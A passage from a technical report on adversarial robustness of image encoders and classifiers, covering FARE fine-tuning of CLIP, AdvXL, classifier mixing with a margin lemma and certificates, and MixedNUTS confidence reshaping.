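Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ_original is a frozen copy of the original. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked picture and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. It uses no labels or text. If training could reduce the loss to zero, the new encoder would give every clean picture its original embedding, and every attacked picture the original embedding of its clean version.

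In practice the loss stays above zero, but Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in a picture's embedding has a limited effect. The picture's similarity to any phrase changes by at most twice the distance the embedding has moved, divided by the embedding's length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

They fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet with a ten-step attack. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put the new encoders into LLaVA without changing anything else. The table averages two captioning scores, which can exceed 100, and two question-answering accuracies, so its numbers are not percentages.

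| Image encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

With the smaller perturbation budget in training, TeCoA lowered LLaVA's performance without an attack by almost 15 points, while FARE lowered it by about 5. FARE also did better under attack in LLaVA, though in OpenFlamingo the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 was slightly ahead against the larger attack. Much of the drop in performance without an attack therefore came from the choice of training loss and was avoidable.

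Even the best encoder loses more than half its score when attacked at 4/255, but it does much better when the attacker needs one specific output. In one example, LLaVA with the original CLIP answered an altered street photograph with a web link chosen by the attacker. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA still described a busy street. The encoders trained at 2/255 did not fully resist such attacks.

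Zero-shot classification shows FARE in a less favourable light. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, compare the methods on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, food and satellite images, using a smaller CLIP model and a budget of only 1/255. Averaging their results gives:

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.6% | 2.4% |
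| FARE | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| TeCoA | 33.9% | 21.1% |

On Food101, a dataset of food images, clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 55.3% with FARE and to 30.0% with TeCoA. TeCoA was more robust on all nine datasets, so FARE trades some robustness for clean accuracy here. The attack was a ten-step PGD, which is much weaker than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower. Fu and Zhang also list higher scores for defences that leave CLIP's weights unchanged, but they tested those with the same weak attack.

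These results support the claim that adversarial fine-tuning can damage what a large model has learned. They also show that the damage depends heavily on the method.

### More data without adversarial training

If large models became robust simply by seeing more pictures, there would be little need to join robust training to them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the attack, and fitted a line to the results:

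attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Ten times as much data therefore lowers the success rate by about 3.2 percentage points. Across the study's whole range, an increase of more than 18,000-fold, the fitted line falls only from about 36% to 23%. In a separate fit for model size, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 13.4 points.

Even the 3.2 points may overstate the effect of more data, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models nearly matched it but trained on about 155 times as many images.

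The attacks in this study were very different from those in other robustness research. Zimmerli and colleagues overlaid geometric patterns on pictures, changed their colours, added noise and used artistic versions of the same objects. They did not limit the size of the changes or use gradients. Results against small gradient-based changes are far worse. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, yet a change of 1/255 cut its average accuracy to 2.4% in Fu and Zhang's comparison.

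### Adversarial training on a billion images

The strongest evidence against the compatibility argument comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Wang, Li and colleagues used their method, AdvXL, to adversarially train image models with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. Previous adversarially trained models had at most about 200 million parameters.

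Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so the training used the same kind of image-text matching task as CLIP, with a frozen, pre-trained text encoder. For each batch, the attack altered the pictures to make them match their captions as badly as possible, and the image encoder then learned to match the altered pictures correctly. Image-text matching and adversarial training can evidently work together if the attack targets the matching task.

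To make this affordable, they split the training into two stages:

1. In a long first stage, the model trains on small pictures with a weak attack. The default is 112 by 112 pixels and a single PGD step.
2. In a short second stage, it trains on full-size pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three steps.

Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter of the pixels and cuts computation by about 75%. In a trial on ImageNet with a smaller model, clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

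The largest AdvXL model has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual 4/255 budget, 11.4 points above the previous record. It is well ahead of the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, which has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of the median standard model in that comparison (82.60%), though 7 points below the best. It also set records against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

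AdvXL encoders also seem useful in larger systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models with these encoders generally withstood attacks better than those with FARE encoders.

However, Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL's image encoder adversarially from the start rather than making an existing one robust. Only the text encoder was already trained. The image encoder's embeddings also differ from CLIP's, so it can't simply replace the encoder in LLaVA as FARE can. In the code repository, the team lists 12 billion samples for the first training stage of the largest model, close to the 12.8 billion that CLIP's image encoder processed, although AdvXL's images were only 84 by 84 pixels at that stage.

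Starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet takes much less work, but the robustness may be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues trained pre-trained ResNet-50 networks for three more epochs on ImageNet, with geometric patterns over half of the pictures. The networks got better at recognising pictures under new arrangements of the patterns, but not under patterns in new colours.

### Principle or cost

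The mismatch of objectives is not a fundamental obstacle. AdvXL trains against attacks on the image-text task, and FARE adds robustness to a finished encoder without retraining the systems that use it. Combining training methods is also a practical problem, because only some combinations work and testing each one requires another adversarial training run.

The loss of clean accuracy may be more fundamental, but researchers disagree. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that found the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to be inherent, while Bai, Anderson and colleagues cite work arguing that the standard datasets allow a classifier to have both. So far, scaling up has not closed the gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best standard models.

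Someone who already has an accurate pre-trained model can fine-tune it for robustness or train a robust replacement from scratch. Fine-tuning needs little computation but lowers accuracy, by 5 to 11 points for LLaVA with FARE. Training from scratch gives better results but needs computation comparable to the original pre-training. The work also has to be repeated for every new model. These drawbacks make it attractive to leave the accurate model unchanged and get the robustness from a second one.

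## Mixing the outputs of an accurate and a robust classifier

A simple way to get robustness from a second model is to run both models on the same picture and take a weighted average of their probabilities. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, call the result a mixed classifier. Its output for class i is:

log( (1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x) )

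Here g_i(x) is the standard classifier's probability for class i, and h_i(x) is the robust classifier's. The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.8, the robust classifier's probability gets 80% of the weight in the average. Unlike β in TRADES, α can be changed without retraining.

Many people might try this formula first, but Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi reached it by starting from a method for two-class problems and removing most of its parts.

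### Locally biased smoothing

*Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2022) points out that the usual randomised smoothing, which averages outputs over noisy copies of the input, cannot help even a linear classifier, the simplest kind. With two classes, +1 and −1, a linear classifier computes a score g(x) = a · x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the sign of the score gives the class. Adding noise ε changes the score by a · ε, which averages to zero if the noise does, so smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged.

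They therefore let the noise have a non-zero average that depends on the picture. For a picture of class +1, the best average shift is the one that raises the score most, and for class −1 it is the one that lowers it most. If the shift can have a size of at most γ, the best smoothed score is:

g(x) + γ · y(x) · ‖a‖*

Here y(x) is the true class, +1 or −1, and ‖a‖* is the most that a shift of size one can change the score. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ‖a‖* equals the sum of the absolute values of the weights in a. For a neural network, the gradient of the score replaces a. The formula gives the average directly, so the method needs no random sampling.

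The correction to the classifier's score depends on the true class, which is what the classifier is supposed to find. Anderson and Sojoudi substituted a guess from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar picture in a stored set and copies its label. The guess only determines whether the correction raises or lowers the score. Suppose the score is −0.2, the gradient term is 5 and γ is 0.1. A guess of +1 adds 0.5, which raises the score to 0.3 and changes the answer. The same guess would raise a score of −0.8 only to −0.3, leaving the answer unchanged.

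As γ grows, the combined classifier approaches the nearest-neighbour classifier. Adding more noise in ordinary smoothing moves the classifier towards one that gives every picture the same label. Both methods start from an accurate classifier and move towards a limiting one, which Anderson and Sojoudi argued should itself be robust.

Anderson and Sojoudi tested the combined classifier on telling handwritten eights from other digits, with only ten stored pictures. The nearest-neighbour classifier withstood the attacks, and so did the combined classifier once γ was large enough. The accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the noise increased. However, the attacks targeted the original network and not the combined classifier, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the result.

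### Replacing the nearest neighbour with a robust network

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are too weak for harder pictures. On CIFAR-10 they get only about 35% of clean test pictures right, while an adversarially trained ResNet gets about 50% right under attack. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi therefore used a robust network as the guide. It gives a number for every class instead of a single +1 or −1, so they applied the formula to each class separately:

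g_i(x) + γ · h_i(x) · ‖∇g_i(x)‖*

This version has a flaw. A class with a very large gradient can get the highest total even when both classifiers consider it unlikely. Dividing by 1 + γ‖∇g_i(x)‖* removes the problem, because the result is then a weighted average of g_i and h_i. They next asked whether the gradient was the right way to set the weights, and replaced it with a general term R_i(x):

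( g_i(x) + γ · R_i(x) · h_i(x) ) / ( 1 + γ · R_i(x) )

They compared four choices for R_i(x):

- the size of the standard classifier's gradient for each class
- the size of its gradient for the top class only
- the ratio of the two classifiers' gradient sizes
- the constant 1

The gradients were meant to give the robust network more weight where a steep slope suggests a fragile prediction, but the constant worked best. In their longer paper on adaptive smoothing, Bai, Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient describes the slope at only one point. An attacker can move anywhere within the budget, including to a point where the slope is gentle and the standard classifier regains its influence. The constant also makes the mix faster to run and lowers the risk of gradient masking.

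With R_i(x) = 1, the expression becomes (g_i + γh_i) / (1 + γ). Setting α = γ / (1 + γ) gives (1 − α)g_i + αh_i, so γ = 4 corresponds to α = 0.8. The expression no longer includes the noise, the gradient or the nearest neighbour.

The logarithm allows the mixed classifier to be tested properly with standard attacks, which take logits as input and apply softmax themselves. If the classifier output probabilities instead, softmax would be applied twice, and with ten classes a probability of 100% would become only 23%. The loss would then respond only weakly to changes in the image, which can mask the gradient. Taking the logarithm avoids this because applying softmax to the logarithms returns the original probabilities. It also leaves the predicted class unchanged.

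### Why probabilities work better than logits

One could also average the two models' logits instead of their probabilities. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi compared the two methods on three pairs of networks, and averaging probabilities gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness for all three. The experiments covered different architectures, two kinds of robust training, and both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

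Mixing probabilities limits the standard classifier's influence because a probability cannot exceed 1. However badly an attack fools the standard classifier, that classifier can add at most 1 − α to the total for a wrong class, which is 0.2 at α = 0.8. Logits have no maximum, so with mixed logits, a large enough logit from the standard classifier can outweigh the robust classifier at any α below 1.

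Suppose there are two classes, and the robust classifier gives the right one a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 0. An attack drives the standard classifier's logits to −10 for the right class and 10 for the wrong one. Averaging the logits with a weight of α = 0.8 on the robust classifier gives −0.4 for the right class and 2 for the wrong one, so the mixed classifier picks the wrong class. If the logits are first converted to probabilities, the robust classifier's outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the standard classifier's are almost exactly 0 and 1. Averaging these with the same weight gives about 0.70 for the right class and 0.30 for the wrong one, so the mixed classifier picks the right class.

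### The margin lemma

The cap of 1 − α leads to a guarantee. Let y be the robust classifier's choice for the clean picture x, and let its margin be the gap in probability between y and the next most likely class. The lemma states:

If α is at least 1/2 and the robust classifier prefers y by a margin of at least (1 − α)/α under every change within the budget, then the mixed classifier also chooses y under every such change.

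To prove it, take any permitted change δ and any other class i. Before the logarithm, y leads i in the mix by:

(1 − α) · (g_y − g_i) + α · (h_y − h_i)

with all four probabilities taken at the altered picture x + δ.

1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_i is at least −1. The first term is therefore at least −(1 − α).
2. By assumption, h_y − h_i is at least (1 − α)/α. Multiplying by α shows that the second term is at least 1 − α.
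3. The sum is therefore at least zero, so class i cannot overtake y.

If the margin equals the threshold, the two classes can tie, and a larger margin gives y the highest score outright. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker finds δ, so it also covers adaptive attacks. It also doesn't assume that y is correct, so the lemma preserves the robust classifier's prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

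The threshold falls quickly as α rises:

| Mixing weight α | Margin the robust classifier needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 |

Below α = 0.5 the required margin would exceed 1, which no classifier can reach.

The bound is also tight, meaning that no smaller threshold would work for every standard classifier. Suppose the robust classifier's margin over class i is less than (1 − α)/α at some altered picture. A standard classifier that gives class i a probability of 1 there contributes −(1 − α) to the lead of y, and the robust classifier contributes less than 1 − α. The lead is therefore negative, and the mix chooses i. A better guarantee than the lemma's would need some information about how the standard classifier behaves under attack.

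### A worked example

This example has three classes, A, B and C. A is correct and α = 0.8, so the threshold is 0.25. Each cell lists the probabilities of A, B and C, in that order.

| Situation | Robust classifier | Standard classifier | Mix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, robust margin 0.30 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 | A, correct |
| Attack, robust margin 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40, 0.52, 0.08 | B, wrong |
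| No attack, robust classifier wrong by 0.04 | 0.38, 0.42, 0.20 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.34, 0.16 | A, correct |

In the top row, the attack has completely fooled the standard classifier, but the robust classifier's margin is above the threshold, so the mixture is still correct, by 0.48 to 0.44. In the middle row, the robust classifier alone would have been right, but its margin of 0.10 is too small, so adding the standard classifier makes the answer wrong.

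The last row shows the benefit of mixing, where the standard classifier corrects the robust classifier's mistake on an unaltered picture. The robust classifier scores the wrong class slightly higher than the right one, 0.42 to 0.38. The same threshold limits these corrections, so if the robust classifier scores the wrong class more than 0.25 higher, the standard classifier cannot correct it even with full confidence in the right class.

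Lowering α raises the threshold, so the standard classifier can correct more mistakes on clean images but can also overturn more correct predictions under attack. Mixing therefore works well only if the robust classifier tends to have larger margins when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

### Margins in real classifiers

Bai, Anderson and colleagues measured these margins for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one standard and one adversarially trained:

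| Classifier and test | Accuracy | Average margin when right | Average margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Standard, 20-step PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, 20-step PGD | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Robust, AutoAttack | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, as mixing requires. Its average margin is 0.768 when it is right under PGD and 0.434 when it is wrong on clean images. The standard classifier shows almost the opposite pattern, since it is most confident when an attack has fooled it. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the lemma already assumes the worst case for the standard classifier.

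The median margins are further apart than the averages, at 0.933 for the robust classifier's correct answers under attack and 0.378 for its mistakes on clean inputs. Putting these medians into the lemma gives a rough range for α of 0.52 to 0.73. Above 0.52, at least half of the correct answers under attack should survive, and below 0.73, at least half of the clean mistakes could be corrected. These are estimates, because a stronger attack than PGD might find smaller margins.

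The measured accuracy of the mix is consistent with this explanation. As α passed 0.5, accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole mix jumped from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust classifier's accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly as α rose further. Across the three pairs of networks used to compare probabilities with logits, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi report that mixing could halve the robust classifier's clean error rate while keeping 80% of its accuracy under attack. They used PGD attacks with 10 or 20 steps, not AutoAttack, for these tests.

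The result of mixing depends on the margins, so one can also try to improve them first. Bai and colleagues later did this in MixedNUTS by changing the classifiers' confidence but not their predicted classes.

### The robustness ceiling

The lemma gives a lower bound on the mix's robustness, and there is usually an upper bound too. Suppose an altered picture makes both classifiers prefer the same wrong class k to the right class y. Then g_k − g_y and h_k − h_y are both positive, so their weighted sum is positive for every α, and the mix also misclassifies the picture.

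Now suppose the standard classifier is so fragile that this is always possible. Whenever an attacker can fool the robust classifier on a picture, they can also find a change that fools both classifiers in the same direction. The mix then fails on every picture where the robust classifier can fail. Its robust accuracy lies between two figures:

- at least the share of pictures on which the robust classifier is right and keeps a margin of (1 − α)/α under every permitted change
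- at most the robust classifier's own robust accuracy

The maximum depends on a single perturbation working against both models. A separate perturbation for each model, even within the budget, isn't enough. If one perturbation fools both models but towards different classes, the mix may still be right. Suppose α = 0.8, the robust classifier gives 0.45 to the right class A, 0.05 to B and 0.50 to C, and the standard classifier gives them 0.40, 0.60 and 0. Both classifiers are wrong, but the mix is right because it gives A 0.44, B 0.16 and C 0.40.

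Attacks on the two models differ. Bai, Anderson and colleagues attacked mixes with various weights, then tested each classifier separately on the altered pictures. When the attack targeted only the robust classifier, the standard one was more accurate on the resulting pictures. But once the attacked mix gave the standard classifier a weight of just 0.33%, the robust classifier was again more accurate. An attacker who takes both models into account can therefore usually fool the standard one as well, so the ceiling holds in practice.

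In MixedNUTS, the mixed classifiers made 1.5% to 4.7% more errors under attack than the robust classifiers they included, depending on the dataset.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to report an exception in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*. A mixture of experts is a network with several sub-networks and a router that chooses which to use for each input. They mixed a standard and a robust network of this kind on CIFAR-10. At α = 0.9, the mix had 70.73% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 69.09% for the robust network alone.

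However, their other tests show that this attack was too weak. When they attacked only the standard member and tested the mix on the resulting images, its accuracy fell to 60.87%. Someone attacking the whole mix could have used the same images, so its true robust accuracy is no higher than that. The problem was worse under AutoAttack at α = 0.7, where attacking the whole mix left 33.64% accuracy and attacking only the standard member left 14.34%. As described earlier, one warning sign of a stuck gradient attack is that an attack with less information does better. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the two members together, but that gives up the advantage of using finished models.

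Bai, Anderson and colleagues ran the same check on their own ResNet-18 mix. For every α above 0.55, attacking the whole mix lowered its accuracy at least as much as attacking either classifier alone, as it should.

The ceiling also applies to only one threat model at a time. Bai, Anderson and colleagues cite *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark that uses kinds of attack the models were not trained against, as finding that their mix was more robust than the robust classifier in it. This is consistent with the argument above, because a robust classifier may have little extra resistance to an unfamiliar attack, and the same change to an input may not fool both models.

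Letting α vary from picture to picture does not remove the limit. Bai, Anderson and colleagues prove that some rule for choosing α would make the mix right whenever either classifier is right. However, the rule in their proof uses the standard classifier exactly when its answer is correct, which requires knowing the correct answer. They trained another network to approximate such a rule, so this version requires training. No value of α helps when a picture fools both classifiers into choosing the same wrong class.

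### Certificates for mixed classifiers

The lemma becomes a certificate if one can prove how fast the robust classifier's probabilities change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. Let L_y and L_i be the constants for the robust classifier's probabilities of classes y and i. A change of size r can then reduce the margin between them by at most (L_y + L_i) × r. The mix keeps its answer as long as the remaining margin is at least (1 − α)/α, which gives a certified radius of:

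r = min over i ≠ y of [ h_y(x) − h_i(x) − (1 − α)/α ] / ( L_y + L_i )

The certificate holds for any norm, provided the Lipschitz constants use the same one. Suppose both constants are 0.8 and the margin on the clean picture is 0.85. The robust classifier alone has a certified radius of 0.85/1.6, or 0.53. Mixing at α = 0.8 reduces it to (0.85 − 0.25)/1.6, or 0.38. If the constants are the same for all classes, mixing reduces every radius by the same amount, 0.16 in this example, and pictures whose original radius was smaller than that lose their certificate.

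A constant of 0.8 is what randomised smoothing guarantees in the ℓ2 norm when the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1. For such models, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi also prove a larger radius:

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹( α · h_y(x) ) − Φ⁻¹( α · h_y′(x) + 1 − α ) ]

Here y′ is the runner-up class, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 1 and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, which again differ by 0.85, the smoothed classifier alone has a radius of 1.46. Mixing at α = 0.8 reduces the radius to 0.64. The radius falls this much because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 0 and 1, and mixing keeps the probabilities in the formula away from both ends. Even if the smoothed classifier were certain, the mix could not certify a radius above 0.84 at this α.

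To see whether mixing is worthwhile, they compared models with equal clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They mixed a smoothed classifier that used a lot of noise with a standard classifier of 97.25% clean accuracy, and chose α so that the mix had the same clean accuracy as a second smoothed classifier that used less noise. Each smoothed classifier averaged over 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, so running the standard classifier once per picture added almost no computation.

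With the Lipschitz certificate, the mix certified more pictures than the low-noise classifier at large radii but fewer at small radii. Bai, Anderson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger standard classifier and concluded that mixing improves the certified trade-off. That conclusion depends on the Lipschitz certificate, which is the looser of the two. With the tighter certificate, which was available for every model in the comparison, the low-noise classifier certified more pictures than the mix. Bai, Anderson and colleagues suspect that smoothed classifiers are poorly suited to mixing because they often give right answers with small margins under large changes. The Lipschitz result could still matter for robust classifiers that have no tighter certificate.

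Certificates also do not cover the main benefit of mixing, the extra clean accuracy. They only guarantee that the mix agrees with the robust classifier, so they cannot certify a picture that the robust classifier gets wrong and the standard one corrects. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead routes pictures between smoothed classifiers suited to small and large radii.

Most adversarially trained networks have no useful proven Lipschitz constant. Bai, Anderson and colleagues estimated one for a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 with a PGD-like search for the largest change in each class's probability. Within the 8/255 budget, the average change was about 0.125, which they take as a sign that the theory is relevant to such networks. But this average covers ten classes, most of which usually have probabilities near zero, so the two classes that decide the margin could change much more. The search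 can also miss the largest change, so the estimate is not a certificate.

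## Adjusting confidence before mixing: MixedNUTS

Mixing works best when the robust classifier has large margins on attacked inputs it classifies correctly and small margins on clean inputs it misclassifies. Bai and colleagues designed MixedNUTS to widen this difference before mixing. It applies fixed formulas to the outputs of two pre-trained classifiers without changing their weights.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

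Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi had already found this difference in one robust ResNet-18. To see how common it is, Bai and colleagues measured nine robust models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They first put all the logits on the same scale, so that a model with generally large logits would not show a larger difference for that reason alone. Then, for each model, they subtracted the median margin of its mistakes on clean inputs from the median margin of its correct answers under attack.

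| Robust models | Gap between the two medians |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (four models) | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (one model) | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ (two models) | 0.48 and 0.58 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ (two models) | 0.71 and 0.76 |

The gaps are all positive but vary widely, so some robust models are much better suited to mixing than others. Robust accuracy is a poor predictor of which ones, because it correlated little with the margins. Bai and colleagues suggest choosing between two robust models by counting the images on which each withstands attack with some margin.

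*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), an independent study, supports the pattern with far more models. It compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with networks of the same architectures trained without any defence. Under PGD, the standard networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust ones were more confident when right.

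On clean pictures, however, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in standard and robust models. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, it separated them nearly as well in standard models as in robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models have overfitted to the gradient attacks used in their training. The contrast that MixedNUTS relies on may therefore be specific to gradient attacks, although a white-box attacker would normally use these.

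Network design also affects confidence. Two robust models in the study had low confidence in all their predictions, and were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. One normalised its internal features in an unusual way, and the other combined three networks. Their standard counterparts behaved similarly, so the cause was probably the architecture and not the adversarial training.

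A later study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), seems to contradict these findings. On models similar to those of Grabinski and colleagues, it reproduced the result that adversarial training improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On a broader set of models, it found that adversarial training made calibration worse. But mixing doesn't need good calibration. It needs correct answers to have larger margins than mistakes. For example, a model that is 60% confident whenever it is right and 30% confident whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but it would work very well in a mix.

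### Turning the standard classifier into a single vote

The standard classifier's confidence is misleading under attack, so MixedNUTS discards it altogether.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence by dividing all the logits by a constant T before softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the classifier more confident without changing its answer. In the limit as T approaches zero, the top class gets a probability of 1 and all the others get 0, so the standard classifier has a margin of exactly 1 on every picture, whether it is right or wrong.

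Making the classifier's vote fully confident adds little to its influence when it has been fooled, because its margin was already close to 1 in those cases. The vote mostly helps on clean pictures, where the classifier may be right but not fully confident.

The measured benefit is small. With clean accuracy held at 82.8% on 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, Bai and colleagues got 41.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with the original probabilities, 41.4% with T = 0.5 and 41.6% with the single vote, a gain of at most three pictures. Standard classifiers are usually so confident already that adjusting their probabilities changes little. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop others from copying a classifier through its outputs, the CIFAR-10 classifier's median top probability was above 0.99999. On CIFAR-100, the median probability for all the other classes combined was about 0.6%.

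The vote is more useful for simplifying the analysis. The margin lemma allows for the worst case, in which the standard classifier assigns probability 1 to a different class. With a vote, this happens whenever the two classifiers disagree, so the mixture predicts the robust classifier's class if the robust classifier's probability for it exceeds its probability for the other class by more than the lemma's threshold of (1 − α)/α. That leaves only the robust classifier's confidence to adjust.

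MixedNUTS therefore needs only a label from the standard classifier. Its owner can later replace that classifier with a better one without searching for new settings. But the vote has no usable gradient, so anyone testing the mix has to give the attack a smooth substitute for it.

### Reshaping the robust classifier's logits

Temperature scaling would also change the robust classifier's confidence, but it treats confident and unconfident predictions alike. Bai and colleagues wanted to raise large margins and lower small ones, which requires a nonlinear formula. Let z_i be the robust classifier's logit for class i. MixedNUTS computes:

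u_i = GELU( (z_i − mean) / sd + c )

new logit_i = s · sign(u_i) · |u_i|^p

The mean and the standard deviation (sd) are those of the logits for that one picture. The calculation has five steps:

1. Normalise the logits so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without this, the later steps would depend on how large a model's logits happen to be.
2. Add c, which is negative in practice, so that only the leading classes stay above zero.
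3. Apply GELU, a function that multiplies a number x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It turns 2 into 1.95 and −2 into −0.05, so it keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.
4. Raise the size of each result to the power p and keep its sign. With p = 3, 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 while 2 grows to 8.
5. Multiply by s, which sets the overall level of confidence.

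Softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities for mixing. On ImageNet, the normalisation uses only the 250 highest logits, because the other 750 have almost no effect on the prediction but would distort the mean and standard deviation.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the transformation with two sets of three logits. The table below applies the formula to these logits with c = −0.5, p = 3 and s = 10, settings chosen for this report to keep the arithmetic simple. Each cell lists the values for classes A, B and C.

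| Stage | Large margin | Small margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 1.0, −1.1, −1.0 | −1.0, 1.1, 1.0 |
| Original probabilities | 0.80, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.49, 0.45 |
| Normalised | 1.41, −0.76, −0.65 | −1.41, 0.76, 0.65 |
| After adding c | 0.91, −1.26, −1.15 | −1.91, 0.26, 0.15 |
| After GELU | 0.75, −0.13, −0.14 | −0.05, 0.16, 0.09 |
| After the power p | 0.419, −0.002, −0.003 | −0.0002, 0.0038, 0.0007 |
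| After multiplying by s | 4.19, −0.02, −0.03 | −0.002, 0.038, 0.007 |
| New probabilities | 0.971, 0.014, 0.014 | 0.328, 0.341, 0.331 |
| Margin, before and after | 0.69 → 0.96 | 0.047 → 0.010 |

In the first case, A is clearly the most likely class, and the transformation increases its lead. In the second, B and C are close, and the transformation makes all three classes almost equally likely.

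Suppose the first case is a correct answer on an attacked image, and the second is a mistake on a clean image whose correct class is C. With the original probabilities, any α between about 0.59 and 0.955 gives the correct class for both images. After the transformation, the range widens to about 0.51 to 0.99.

### Changing the order of the margins

A transformation of the margins helps only if it changes their order, so that more mistakes on clean images have smaller margins than correct answers on attacked images. If it stretched every margin but kept the order the same, adjusting α alone would sort the images just as well.

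Normalisation is one step that can do this. Bai and colleagues compare the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1), where all three classes score about the same, with (−2, 1, 1.1), where one class is effectively ruled out and the other two are close. Applying softmax alone gives margins of 0.035 and 0.049, so the second prediction looks slightly more confident. Normalising first gives 0.51 and 0.03, which reverses the order.

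This helps if mistakes typically involve close competition between two classes more than general uncertainty. Bai and colleagues consider that likely, and their measurements partly support it. The table shows the gap between the median margin of correct answers under AutoAttack and the median margin of mistakes on clean inputs, for the robust model in each of their three main mixes.

| Dataset | Original logits | After normalisation | After the full transformation |
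|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.534 | 0.386 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.376 | 0.481 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet | 0.525 | 0.837 | 0.980 |

Normalisation widened the gap on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but narrowed it on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't always help on its own. The full transformation brought all three gaps close to 1, the largest possible value. These figures overstate the separation because they compare only the middle of each group. The choice of α depends on the weakest correct answers under attack, and many clean mistakes still have larger margins than those answers.

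### Choosing the settings

The transformation has three settings, s, p and c, and the mix adds a fourth, α. Bai and colleagues choose them by solving this problem:

minimise: the share of the robust classifier's clean mistakes with a margin of at least (1 − α)/α

subject to: at least a share β of its correct answers under attack having a margin of at least (1 − α)/α

The first line counts the mistakes that the standard classifier cannot correct. The second line preserves most of the robustness by requiring the mix to keep at least a fraction β of the robust classifier's successes. MixedNUTS sets β to 98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet.

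Solving this exactly would take a new attack for every combination of settings, because changing the settings changes which alteration lowers the margin most. The algorithm avoids this by attacking the robust classifier only once, with normalised logits but no other transformation:

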